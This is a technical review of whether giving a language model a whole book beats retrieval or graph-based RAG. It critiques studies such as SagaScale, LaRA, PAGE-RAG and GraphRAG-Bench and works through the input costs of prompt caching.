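| Model | Test | Shorter prompts | Longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's MRCR, eight items | 100% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
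| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's MRCR, eight items | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google's MRCR, eight items | 91.8% (average at 128,000) | 54.0% (1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, several steps | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, several steps | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |

Rows for different tests are not comparable. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so a user who chooses a lower level may see lower scores.

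Since these models came out, OpenAI has launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has launched Gemini 4, which may well do better than a Flash model from July. Anthropic compares Claude Fable 5.2 with its competitors on 14 benchmarks, but none specifically tests long prompts. The Mythos 5 scores are the closest substitute. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Mythos 5 is an earlier version.

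"Lost in the middle" is the older finding that holds up least well. If MRCR spreads its requests through the conversation, a model that scores 100% on prompts of up to 512,000 tokens cannot be missing those in the middle. GPT-6 Astra also no longer confuses similar passages much. *Crusoe*, at 150,000 to 200,000 tokens, is shorter than any prompt in OpenAI's two ranges, so users have little reason to worry that GPT-6 Astra will overlook a sentence in a novel.

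Combining several pieces of evidence still gets harder in long prompts. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on a GraphWalks task that asks only which nodes link directly to a given one. When it had to follow links over several steps, its score fell from 91.1 on a shorter prompt to 79.4 at a million tokens. This drop resembles the losses on inferences in the Balzac test and on questions across documents in Roig's. But a longer GraphWalks prompt also contains more of the network, so the drop may come from a harder task as much as from length. None of the tests uses blank filler, so it is unknown whether filler would still hurt these models.

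Neither MRCR nor GraphWalks is designed to measure fabrication, and Roig tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Gemini 2.5 Flash found nearly every planted fact but still made up answers to about one in seven questions that the text did not answer. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores therefore don't show whether it would make up answers to such questions.

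## Does retrieval match giving the model the whole book, and what does each cost?

Zhang and Marfurt conclude that GroundedKG-RAG performs on par with full-context prompting at a smaller cost, and that it outperforms GraphRAG on every metric. They tested it on three books with about 30 questions each, and gpt-5-nano wrote the answers. They ran GraphRAG only on *Peter Rabbit*, because it calls a language model so many times. These are their scores:

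| Book | Text in the prompt | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Exact match | Sequence match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Peter Rabbit* | none | 22 | 49 | 16 | 16 |
| | full text | 32 | 59 | 13 | 16 |
| | GraphRAG | 8 | 63 | 16 | 20 |
| | GroundedKG-RAG | 34 | 62 | 16 | 23 |
| *The Phantom of the Opera* | none | 25 | 49 | 17 | 17 |
| | full text | 36 | 62 | 34 | 37 |
| | GroundedKG-RAG | 36 | 56 | 34 | 37 |
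| *Robinson Crusoe* | none | 8 | 25 | 13 | 13 |
| | full text | 31 | 55 | 36 | 36 |
| | GroundedKG-RAG | 30 | 46 | 40 | 43 |

Retrieval and the full text score almost the same on all three books in ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording. In BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, retrieval is slightly ahead on *Peter Rabbit* but 6 points behind on *Phantom* and 9 behind on *Crusoe*.

The model's score with no text shows what it could answer from memory. Compared with that baseline, the full text of *Phantom* raised BERTScore by 13 points and retrieval raised it by 7. On *Crusoe*, the gains were 30 and 21. In ROUGE-L, both methods gained 11 points on *Phantom*, while on *Crusoe* the full text gained 23 and retrieval 22. Retrieval kept about half to 70% of the full text's benefit by BERTScore, and all or nearly all of it by ROUGE-L.

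The two metrics could disagree because BERTScore gives more credit than ROUGE-L to wrong answers that are close in meaning to the reference. If the reference answer is "jacket", then "coat" and a statement that the answer can't be found both score zero in ROUGE-L, but "coat" scores higher in BERTScore. The pattern in the table would appear if the model with the full text tended to give wrong answers that were close to the reference, while the model with retrieved sentences gave answers that were far from it whenever the search had failed. This is only a guess, because Zhang and Marfurt don't publish the individual answers.

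### Do the scores support the claims?

The claim of parity rests on very few questions. On *Crusoe*, retrieval scored an exact match on 12 of 30 questions (40%) and the full text on 11 (36%), a difference of one question. Even if every question on which the two methods differed had favoured the same one, it would take six such questions, a gap of 20 points, for a standard sign test to find the difference significant at the 5% level. The exact-match scores are therefore compatible with parity, but also with a sizeable advantage for either method. The BERTScore gaps are harder to dismiss because they favour the same method on both long books, and Zhang and Marfurt acknowledge that longer books remain a problem for their system.

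The claim about GraphRAG conflicts with the table. GraphRAG has a higher BERTScore (63 against 62) and ties on exact match. GroundedKG-RAG leads by one question in sequence match and by 26 points in ROUGE-L, though the length of GraphRAG's answers may explain much of the ROUGE-L gap. A story of about a thousand words is a strange test for GraphRAG, which Microsoft built for questions about large collections of documents.

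Nor do the scores show that the answers are better grounded, because all four metrics only compare an answer with a reference.

Zhang and Marfurt report no prices, token counts or running times, but they do report that the retrieved sentences came to about a third of the full text, which is a lot for a search to return. A third of *Crusoe* is 50,000 to 67,000 tokens. Whether sending that much saves money depends on how the provider charges for the whole book, as the prices below show.

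The choice of full-context model may also have helped retrieval. Zhang and Marfurt describe that model, gpt-5-nano, as state of the art, but it was a small, cheap member of its family, and small models tend to perform poorly on long prompts. They also tried the full-size GPT-5 and saw no big difference in answer quality, though they give no scores for it.

### A test with 103 novels

Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *SagaScale*, using 77 English and 26 Chinese novels with a median length of 228,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions from each novel's Wikipedia or Baidu Baike page and matching passages from the book, so, as with NarrativeQA, the questions are about the plot rather than a single sentence. Another model then checked every answer by searching the web.

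Models can answer some questions about famous novels from memory, so Du, Hu and colleagues put all the questions to four strong models without the books and removed any that at least one model got right. This and the other filters cut the set from 11,584 questions to 1,124. The best score on those without the books was 11.7%. The team checked a random 100 by hand and found 95 fully correct.

They compared three methods. Full-context prompting put the novel in the prompt. Simple retrieval supplied the three chunks of 512 tokens that best matched the question. In agentic retrieval, the model wrote its own search queries, read the three chunks that each one returned, and searched again until it thought it had enough, up to a limit of eight searches. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with human ones (a kappa of 0.92). These are the percentages of correct answers for the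 models that could hold a million tokens, plus the one that did best with agentic retrieval:

| Model | Simple retrieval | Agentic retrieval | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 43.5 | 52.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
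| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 47.6 | 64.8 | 13.9 |

With this many questions, a gap of about four points could be due to chance, but a gap of 19 could not. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better with the whole novel than with either kind of search, and its accuracy held steady as the books got longer. GPT-4.1 mini gained nothing from searching repeatedly or from the full text, which fit in its context window but which it evidently could not use.

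The 13.9% for Claude Opus 4 is a poor measure of how well it reads, because its window held 200,000 tokens and Du, Hu and colleagues counted every longer book as a failure. When they included only books that fit each model's window, full-context prompting beat simple retrieval by an average of 10.9 points and agentic retrieval by 4.4.

The simple search was a weak baseline, however. It retrieved three chunks, or 1,536 tokens, which is less than 1% of the median novel, while GroundedKG-RAG retrieved about a third of a book. The results also suggest that the search, not the model, limited accuracy. All the models scored between 43.5% and 52.3% with simple retrieval, and on two thirds of the questions they either all succeeded or all failed, probably depending on whether the three chunks contained the answer. Of the questions that no model could answer this way, 73% were answered by at least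 one model when it could search repeatedly.

SagaScale shows that a strong model does better with the whole novel than with three chunks or a handful of searches. The study didn't test more extensive retrieval, so we can't tell from it how that would compare with the whole novel.

Agentic retrieval also depends on when the model stops searching. Du, Hu and colleagues measured how often each model was wrong when it answered from three chunks instead of saying that it couldn't. Models with more of these errors tended to do relatively well with simple retrieval, where a lucky guess counts as a right answer, and worse with agentic retrieval, probably because they stopped searching too soon. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 48.8% to 40.3% when it was allowed to search for itself.

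The newest model in the table dates from June 2025. Models have since become much better at handling long prompts, and GPT-6 Astra's results on prompts of up to half a million tokens suggest that it would use more of a novel than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. But models have also become better at running searches, so the gap between the two methods could have widened or narrowed.

### Which questions suit which method?

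An average over all questions hides a fairly regular pattern, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for in *LaRA*. They asked 11 models 2,326 questions about novels, academic papers and company reports, using documents of up to 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. They renamed the novels' characters to make memorized answers less useful. For retrieval, they combined embedding and keyword search to select five chunks of 600 tokens.

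The questions came in four kinds. Location questions have an answer in one place. Reasoning questions need an inference or a calculation, and comparison questions need two separate parts of the document. The fourth kind asks about something the document doesn't mention, so the only right answer is to say so. Here are the percentages of correct answers for a strong and a weak model on the longer documents:

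| Question | GPT-4o, full text | GPT-4o, retrieval | Qwen 2.5 7B, full text | Qwen 2.5 7B, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 87.7 | 82.2 | 68.9 | 74.1 |
| Reasoning | 79.4 | 70.3 | 44.7 | 50.9 |
| Comparison | 64.7 | 40.8 | 39.5 | 29.2 |
| Not in the document | 56.3 | 67.3 | 42.5 | 71.0 |
| Overall | 72.0 | 65.2 | 48.9 | 56.3 |

Both models did much better with the full text on comparison questions. A question may describe one side of the comparison in detail and barely mention the other, so a search finds only the first. It may also describe the comparison so abstractly that no passage resembles it. Retrieval was just as clearly better on questions the document doesn't answer, but some of that advantage comes simply from seeing less of the document. A model given five chunks will often be missing the evidence, so it has more reason to say that the answer isn't there, which is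 always correct on these questions.

For the two intermediate kinds of question, GPT-4o did better with the full text and Qwen did better with retrieval. Li, Zhang and colleagues found the same split across most of their models, which is why a comparison that uses only gpt-5-nano warrants caution.

They also report that retrieval overtook the full text as documents grew. Averaged over the 11 models, the full text led by 2.4 points at 32,000 tokens and trailed by 3.7 at 128,000. But on the longer documents, Mistral Nemo scored 15% with the full text and 53% with retrieval. The average gap for the other ten models was about 0.2 points, effectively a tie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro still did better with the full text, by 7 to 10 points.

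These models date from 2024, and the exact figures are obsolete. The difficulty with comparisons should last longer because it arises in the search, so a better answering model can't fix it, though retrieving more text might. When Li, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of retrieved chunks from 5 to 30, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 kept improving, while the 7-billion version peaked somewhere in between and then got worse. A strong model can therefore benefit from more retrieved text than the main experiments in *LaRA* and *SagaScale* provided.

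### Retrieval as a filter for noise

If extra text distracts a model, retrieval might help by leaving it out. *When Context Overwhelms* (2026) tests this with K2-Think-v2, a reasoning model with a million-token context window. The model answered questions with 5 to 100 documents available, up to three quarters of them irrelevant. It received all the documents, only the retrieved parts, or a hybrid of the two.

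On NarrativeQA, the hybrid had the best F1 score at 0.0497, followed by the full text at 0.0481 and retrieval at 0.0351. On HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one document, retrieval had a slightly lower hallucination rate than the full text (10.3% against 12.3%) and a similar F1 score. On a third dataset, of conversations based on several documents, the hallucination rate was 20 to 33% across methods, and more noise did not consistently raise it.

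The F1 scores are so low that they may not measure much. K2-Think-v2 writes out its steps at length, which lowers any word-overlap score and explains why no answer in the study was an exact match. The difference between 0.048 and 0.035 could mean that retrieval missed more of the plot, or only that the model wrote longer answers when it was given less text.

The hallucination rates are easier to interpret, but the difference is small. The study included about 7,160 answers. If they were spread evenly over the three datasets and three methods, each rate is based on about 800 answers, and a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. The filtering effect of retrieval is plausible on this evidence, but it still needs a better test.

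### Can a system choose the method for each question?

Since each method has its own strengths, a system could choose between them for each question. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that the full text consistently gave better answers than retrieval but cost more, and proposed a method called Self-Route that combines the two. The model first tries to answer from the retrieved passages. If it responds that it can't, the system asks again with the full text. The paper reported that Self-Route was much cheaper than always using the full text and came close to it in quality.

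The *LaRA* results show a weakness in Self-Route. When the document doesn't contain the answer, a model given a few passages often correctly responds that the answer is missing. Self-Route treats this as a failed search and tries the question again with the full text, which costs more and makes the model more likely to make up an answer.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Retrieve*, have the model choose before any search takes place. Their system, Pre-Route, shows it the question, the document's type, title and length, and a short extract from the beginning. The model then works through a list of considerations, such as whether the evidence is likely to be in one place or scattered, and picks a method. Chen, Li and colleagues tested this on questions from *LaRA*, with a finer marking scheme that goes up to 4. They call a choice ideal if it picks the full text when that gives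 a better answer, and retrieval otherwise, including when the two tie. These are the results when Qwen3-235B, in its reasoning mode, wrote the answers:

| Method | Average mark | Questions sent to the full text | Ideal choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the full text | 3.51 | 100% | 40% |
| Always retrieval | 3.33 | 0% | 60% |
| Self-Route | 3.34 | 34% | 52% |
| Pre-Route | 3.43 | 27% | 67% |

A router that picks at random is a useful baseline, though Chen, Li and colleagues don't give one. Sending a random 34% of the questions to the full text should score 3.33 + 0.34 × (3.51 − 3.33) = 3.39. Self-Route scored lower, at 3.34. In the five other settings with larger models, Self-Route was sometimes above the random baseline and sometimes below it. Pre-Route beat the baseline in all six settings, by 0.05 to 0.11 marks.

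So a model can tell which questions need the whole document, but not very well. Pre-Route made the ideal choice 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing retrieval. Chen, Li and colleagues also used other *LaRA* questions to help write Pre-Route's list of considerations. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, the same model got 50% right with either router, though Pre-Route used the full text less often (38% of the time, compared with 47% for the other router).

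Chen, Li and colleagues believe that models have an untapped ability to make this choice. When they let a model choose eight times without guidance and counted its best attempt, its accuracy rose from 53% to 87%. This is weak evidence because there are only two options, and eight coin tosses would produce the right one at least once 99.6% of the time.

Making the choice with a small model trained for the job costs $0.00016 per question, compared with $0.028 for reading 100,000 tokens with Qwen3-235B. The second figure assumes the user pays full price each time the model reads the document, but providers now offer large discounts on rereading.

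### What the questions cost

With prompt caching, the provider stores its processed version of a text the first time a user sends it and reuses that version in later requests. Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* both list a 25% surcharge on the first request for the shortest storage period, which is 5 minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. In later requests, the stored text costs between a tenth and a fortieth of the normal input price, depending on the model.

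Take a book of L tokens and n questions. If p is the normal price per token, w the price of storing a token and c the price of rereading one, the input costs are:

Whole book, no caching = n · L · p

Whole book, cached = L · w + (n − 1) · L · c

Retrieved share s of the book, no caching = n · s · L · p

Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens normally, $5 to store and $0.20 to reread. For GPT-6.2 Astra the prices are $8, $10 and $0.40. For a book of 160,000 tokens, which is about the length of *Crusoe*, this gives:

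| Model | Text sent with each question | 1 question | 10 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | whole book, no caching | $0.64 | $6.40 | $64.00 |
| | whole book, cached | $0.80 | $1.09 | $3.97 |
| | a third of the book | $0.21 | $2.13 | $21.33 |
| | three 512-token chunks | $0.01 | $0.06 | $0.61 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | whole book, no caching | $1.28 | $12.80 | $128.00 |
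| | whole book, cached | $1.60 | $2.18 | $7.94 |
| | a third of the book | $0.43 | $4.27 | $42.67 |
| | three 512-token chunks | $0.01 | $0.12 | $1.23 |

These figures leave out the questions, the answers and the cost of building an index. They hold only if the cache lasts until the final question.

For a single question, retrieving a third of the book costs a third as much as sending all of it. But a system can cache the whole book and reuse it, whereas it can't easily cache retrieved text, which changes from one question to the next. By the tenth question, using the cached book costs less than retrieval, and by the hundredth it costs less than a fifth as much.

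This undercuts the claim that GroundedKG-RAG is cheaper than the full text. Even at a tenth of the normal price, the rate for the older GPT-6 Astra, rereading the whole cached book costs less than reading a new third of it. Including the 25% surcharge on the first request, caching the book becomes cheaper overall at the fifth question. Zhang and Marfurt asked about 30 questions per book. At these rates, 30 questions would cost 4.15 times the normal price of reading the book once if the book is cached, and 10 times that price if each question uses an uncached third.

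Over many questions, retrieval saves money on input only if it retrieves a share of the book smaller than c / p. This limit is 10% for GPT-6 Astra, 5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and 2.5% for Claude Fable 5.2. Three chunks are about 1% of this book, well below all of these limits. GroundedKG-RAG would have to retrieve far less text than it does now to save money.

Agentic retrieval is harder to price because the model rereads its earlier results with each new search. With three chunks per search, a model that searches three times reads 18 chunks in all, or about 9,200 tokens. At Opus 5.5's normal price, this costs 3.7 cents, slightly more than the 3.2 cents for rereading the cached book. A model that uses all eight searches reads 108 chunks, or about 55,000 tokens, which is again a third of the book. Caching can reduce this cost too, but the model also has to write its queries,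 and output costs five times as much per token as input.

### When caching does not help

Caching saves money when the questions come close together. If someone asks Opus 5.5 one question a day for 100 days, the cache will be empty each time, and they will pay $64 in total to send the whole book, or $21.33 to send a third of it. OpenAI offers longer storage, keeping a text for 12 hours at two and a half times the normal input price, so 100 questions to GPT-6.2 Astra in one working day would cost $9.54 instead of $7.94.

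At Google's prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash, valid until the end of 2026, keeping this book in the cache costs 8 cents an hour, plus 1.2 cents per question. Sending a third of the book uncached costs 4 cents per question. Once the whole book is in the cache, using it is cheaper at three or more questions an hour.

Some models also cost more per token when the prompt is long. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and the higher rate applies to cached text too. Rereading this book from the cache costs 0.8 cents, while sending a third of it, which stays under the limit, costs 0.53 cents without caching, so retrieval is cheaper with this model however many questions one asks. The input price of Google's third-generation Pro model doubles above 200,000 tokens. This book is under that limit, but the average English novel in *SagaScale* is over it.

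Retrieval also requires computation to build the index. GroundedKG-RAG's parsers ran on a single rented graphics processor, and a simple passage index needs only one embedding per chunk. Systems like GraphRAG have a language model process the whole book at least once and generate a good deal of text about it before anyone asks a question, whereas full-context prompting needs no such preparation.

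For a book that fits in the window and gets many questions in one sitting, the real alternative to the cached full text is a small search. For 100 questions to Opus 5.5, the search costs $0.61 and the cached full text costs $3.97. If Opus 5.5 gained as much from the full text as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in *SagaScale*, where it beat three chunks by 29.5 points, the extra $3.36 would buy about 30 more correct answers, at 11 cents each. Without caching, each extra correct answer would cost about $2.15.

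## Does the graph improve on ordinary passage retrieval?

A graph system may beat full-context prompting because it gives the model a shorter prompt, which any search that finds roughly the right passages would also do. Beating a closed-book model is even weaker evidence for the graph, because almost any relevant text should help a model that otherwise has none. A fair test would compare the graph system with passage retrieval, using the same answering model and amount of retrieved text. Zhang and Marfurt did not test passage retrieval, so we can't tell from their scores what the graph contributed.

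An experiment that uses passage retrieval as a control can still change more than the graph. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.4 agent on 510 difficult questions about Wikipedia. With passage search alone, 18% of its answers were at least partly correct. Adding graph tools raised this to 40%, while using only about a tenth more tokens. The graph consisted of articles, sections, paragraphs and the links between them. But its tools also let the agent read whole sections and articles, which it could not do with passage search alone, so the gain may have come from reading more continuous text rather than from following links.

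The closed-book control did better than both agents, with 51% of its answers at least partly correct. GPT-5.4 was presumably trained on Wikipedia, and Wedge and colleagues told the agents to answer "unknown" if they couldn't find the information. On this test, comparing the graph agent only with the closed-book model would have made the graph look harmful.

### Thirty detective novels

Fu did include passage retrieval when testing graphs of detective novels. A small model, Qwen3.5 9B, answered 234 questions about 30 novels, each with four options to choose from. The last column covers the 140 questions that the model got wrong when it saw only the question and the options:

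| Text in the prompt | Correct, of 234 | Accuracy | Correct, of the 140 harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best graph route | 126 | 53.8% | 60 |
| Passage retrieval | 121 | 51.7% | 51 |
| Compressed version of the whole book | 120 | 51.3% | 52 |
| Last 50,000 characters | 108 | 46.2% | 47 |
| Question and options only | 94 | 40.2% | 0 |

No condition gave the model the whole novel, so the experiment can't compare graphs with full-context prompting.

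The largest gap was between a graph route and the baseline that used the last 50,000 characters. The graph route got 47 questions right that the baseline got wrong, and the reverse happened 29 times. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.0505). But Fu had planned 15 comparisons (five graph routes against three baselines), and one of 15 can easily look this strong by chance. To account for this, the Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.76, so no comparison was significant after correction.

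The graph's lead over passage retrieval is only five questions. Three of the graph routes gave the model the same evidence and differed only in the order of the answer options, and they scored 118, 112 and 118. Reordering the options therefore changed the score by as many as six questions, which is more than the graph's lead.

The best route doesn't isolate the graph's effect either, because it searches separately for each answer option and merges rankings from a keyword search, an embedding search and the graph. The keyword search or the separate queries could account for the five extra answers. Fu also chose this route while inspecting results on the same novels, and so calls the findings exploratory. In a follow-up with 340 questions, a graph route will have to beat an equally expensive passage search by at least five points, but Fu has not yet looked at the results.

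The graph did better on the harder questions, where it led passage retrieval by nine, than on the rest, where it trailed by four. This is what one would expect if the graph were better at finding evidence and the easier questions depended more on guessing or background knowledge. With 140 questions, though, a lead of nine could still be luck. Fu also counts 32 questions that at least one graph route answered correctly and all three baselines missed, but the five graph routes had five chances at each question, compared with three for the baselines. The older graphs in this test lacked much of the evidence, so better graphs might improve the results.

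### PAGE-RAG and a stronger control

In *PAGE-RAG*, Chen and colleagues adapt the graph to the document. The software first profiles the text's form, subject and structure, and whether it mainly tells a story, explains concepts or makes an argument. It may then extract characters, events, places and causes from a novel, or claims, premises and conclusions from a work of theory.

Next, the software merges duplicate entities, checks the relations and links every node and edge to the passages that support it. For *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, this reduced the number of entities from 4,300 to 1,919, and the search used a path through the graph for 39 questions, up from 3. The search adds material from the graph to ordinary passages only when the question seems to need it.

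The control searched the same passages by keyword and by embedding. A reranker, which is a second model that scores how well each passage fits the question, then reordered the results. All systems used the same answering model. The test had 94 answerable questions about Jean Baudrillard's philosophical book *Simulacra and Simulation* and 88 about *One Hundred Years of Solitude*:

| Book | System | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tokens per question | Model tokens to build the index |
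|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simulacra* | PAGE-RAG | 72.3% | 92.6% | 4,213 | 842,000 |
| | passage retrieval | 77.7% | 93.6% | 3,808 | 0 |
| | LightRAG | 80.9% | 85.1% | 9,233 | 686,000 |
| | Microsoft GraphRAG | 52.1% | 67.0% | 3,281 | 1,300,000 |
| *Solitude* | PAGE-RAG | 60.2% | 87.5% | 7,052 | 1,850,000 |
| | passage retrieval | 54.5% | 81.8% | 6,215 | 0 |
| | LightRAG | 64.8% | 81.8% | 15,305 | 1,780,000 |
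| | Microsoft GraphRAG | 48.9% | 70.5% | 3,142 | 4,410,000 |

By lenient accuracy, which presumably accepts partly correct answers, PAGE-RAG was one question behind passage retrieval on Baudrillard and five ahead on the novel. By strict accuracy, it was five behind on Baudrillard and five ahead on the novel, so the two systems tied at 121 of 182 over both books. A graph might well help more with a family saga whose characters recur across many chapters than with a work of theory. LightRAG had the highest strict accuracy, with 133 correct answers, but it used more than twice as many tokens per question as either of the other systems.

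Chen and colleagues also tested PAGE-RAG with parts removed. Without the original passages, lenient accuracy fell from 90.1% to 58.2%, a loss of 58 answers. This shows that the graph can't replace the text, but it doesn't measure how well the graph helps find passages, which is its main job. Without the graph's paths and structural hints, accuracy fell to 87.9%, the same as the control's score over both books. The paths and hints therefore added only four correct answers out of 182, a small gain for the work of building a graph.

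This comparison may understate PAGE-RAG's performance, because the system does not answer when the evidence seems insufficient and so leaves some answerable questions unanswered. With that rule switched off, its lenient accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 87.9% for the control. Chen and colleagues did not test that version without the graph, so the higher accuracy may have come from another part of the system.

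### Single facts and linked facts

An average can hide a real advantage if graphs help with only some questions. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, built a test called GraphRAG-Bench from medical guidelines and lesser-known novels written before the 20th century. They divided the questions by difficulty, from single facts through linked facts to summaries, which ask about things like a character's role in the story. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, the results for the novels were as follows:

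| System | Single facts | Linked facts | Summaries | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieval with reranking | 60.9 | 42.9 | 51.3 | 879 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 1,008 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 49.3 | 50.9 | 64.4 | 38,707 |
| LightRAG | 58.6 | 49.1 | 48.9 | 100,832 |
| HippoRAG | 52.9 | 38.5 | 48.7 | 7,208 |
| RAPTOR | 49.3 | 38.6 | 47.1 | 3,441 |

(The paper's text puts LightRAG's prompts at about 10,000 tokens, a tenth of the figure in its table, so the table may count more than one call to the model.)

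HippoRAG 2 offers the best evidence here that a graph improves on passage retrieval. It used about as much text as passage retrieval and scored about the same on questions about single facts, but it scored 10 points higher on questions about linked facts and 13 points higher on summaries. A graph doesn't guarantee these gains, since the original HippoRAG did worse than passage retrieval on all three kinds of question.

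However, the way Xiang and colleagues wrote their questions favours graphs. They had GPT-4.1 turn the texts into triples, joined the triples into chains and generated the questions from those chains. A question about linked facts had to draw on at least three triples. The questions therefore depend on the kind of connection that a graph stores, which readers' own questions may do less often.

The scoring may also favour short answers. Three quarters of the accuracy score is an F1 score that compares the claims in the answer with those in the reference, so extra claims lower it as well as missing ones. If the reference makes four claims, an answer with all four and six others gets 0.57, while an answer with just three of the four gets 0.86. This may help explain why HippoRAG 2 had higher accuracy than passage retrieval on the summaries, although its answers covered only 71% of the reference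 evidence and those from passage retrieval covered 84%. Each graph system also kept its own default settings for writing answers, so part of its lead could come from a different prompt.

HippoRAG 2's advantage was also much smaller on the medical guidelines, where it led by 3 points on linked facts and trailed by 3 on summaries.

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, avoided the problem of different prompts by saving what each system retrieved and passing it to the same answering program. They also used existing tests instead of generating questions from a graph. These are their results with Llama 3.1 8B, as F1 scores for the first two rows and percentages correct for the rest:

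| Questions | Passage retrieval | HippoRAG 2 | GraphRAG, local search | GraphRAG, global search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (single facts) | 64.8 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 60.0 | 63.0 | 61.7 | 45.2 |
| MultiHop-RAG (mostly linked facts) | 67.0 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 64.4 |
| NovelQA, single facts | 68.7 | 66.3 | 63.4 | 49.7 |
| NovelQA, linked facts | 47.3 | 47.8 | 47.0 | 34.4 |
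| NovelQA, details | 55.3 | 55.8 | 46.9 | 30.9 |
| NovelQA, all questions | 57.1 | 56.5 | 53.0 | 39.2 |

Passage retrieval again did best on single facts. HippoRAG 2 led by about 3 points on the two general tests of linked facts, but by only half a point on linked facts in novels. GraphRAG's global search did worst throughout. It gives the model only high-level community summaries, which may leave out the details these questions ask about.

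Another way to use relations is to add them to the text before searching. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, tried this on a medical database of about 129,000 diseases, drugs, genes and other entities. Its questions often combine several conditions, such as a gene's location in the cell and the processes it takes part in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered them using different kinds of text, and its first choice was correct this often:

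| Text in the prompt | First choice correct |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of entities | 61% |
| Descriptions with each entity's direct relations listed at the end | 70% |
| Descriptions plus a search of an existing expert graph | 64% |
| Descriptions plus a search of a graph built automatically from them | 56% |
| Search of the expert graph alone | 14% |

The relations helped more with ordinary search than with graph search. The scores are consistent with a test of about 109 questions, so the gap between 70% and 64% is only about six questions. The fourth row is the closest to the case of a novel, which doesn't come with an expert graph, and there the graph seems to have made the answers worse. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues attribute this to the poorer quality of the automatic graph.

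### Did the graph find better text or just more?

In most of these comparisons, the graph system also gave the model more text. Han and colleagues tested how much this mattered on MultiHop-RAG, using the larger Llama 3.1 70B. GraphRAG's local search retrieved 9,770 tokens per question, compared with 3,631 for passage retrieval, so they ran passage retrieval again with enough extra chunks to match:

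| Retrieval | All questions | Comparisons | Questions about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, 3,631 tokens | 65.8% | 56.3% | 25.7% |
| Passages, about as many tokens as GraphRAG | 71.0% | 59.6% | 43.7% |
| GraphRAG, 9,770 tokens | 71.2% | 60.2% | 49.1% |

Extra passages closed 5.2 points of GraphRAG's original 5.4-point lead over ordinary passage retrieval. On questions about time, the lead fell from 23 points to 5, which suggests that the graph helps to connect events, but by far less than 23 points.

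A better graph might increase the advantage. When GPT-4o built the graph instead of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, overall accuracy rose to 75.1%, with 58.5% on questions about time. If those prompts were about as long as before, the graph's advantage over the same amount of ordinary text was about 4 points. But when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers, the GPT-4o graph did not improve overall accuracy (68.7%, against 69.0%).

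Han and colleagues also gave the model everything both methods had retrieved. With the 70B model, this raised accuracy on MultiHop-RAG by 6.4% over the better method alone. The two methods find partly different evidence, but the combined prompt was also longer, so this gain needs the same control.

### Questions about themes

Graphs should have their clearest advantage on questions about whole documents, because no single passage contains the answer. These questions rarely have one correct answer, so researchers usually show a language model two answers and ask which is better. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found serious problems with this method.

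Researchers had LightRAG answer the same questions twice and asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the two sets of answers. The sets should have tied, but one won 90% of the time because its answers were longer and always came first. In another test that controlled for order, a 25-token difference between answers of about 200 tokens produced a gap of over 50 percentage points in the win rate. Some of the questions were also poor. Given a *Harry Potter* novel, the usual method for generating questions produced one about how to predict box-office success.

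LightRAG's developers reported that it beat passage retrieval on 66.7% of questions about a set of agriculture textbooks. Zeng and colleagues retested it with new questions written from particular parts of the text. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, matched their lengths, allowed ties and repeated everything 25 times. LightRAG then won only 39.1%, and passage retrieval did better overall. Part of the drop comes from allowing ties, which made up over 20% of results in most comparisons. FastGraphRAG, another graph system, still beat passage retrieval, but by less than 10 points. The new questions also came from a knowledge graph, which if anything should have helped the graph systems.

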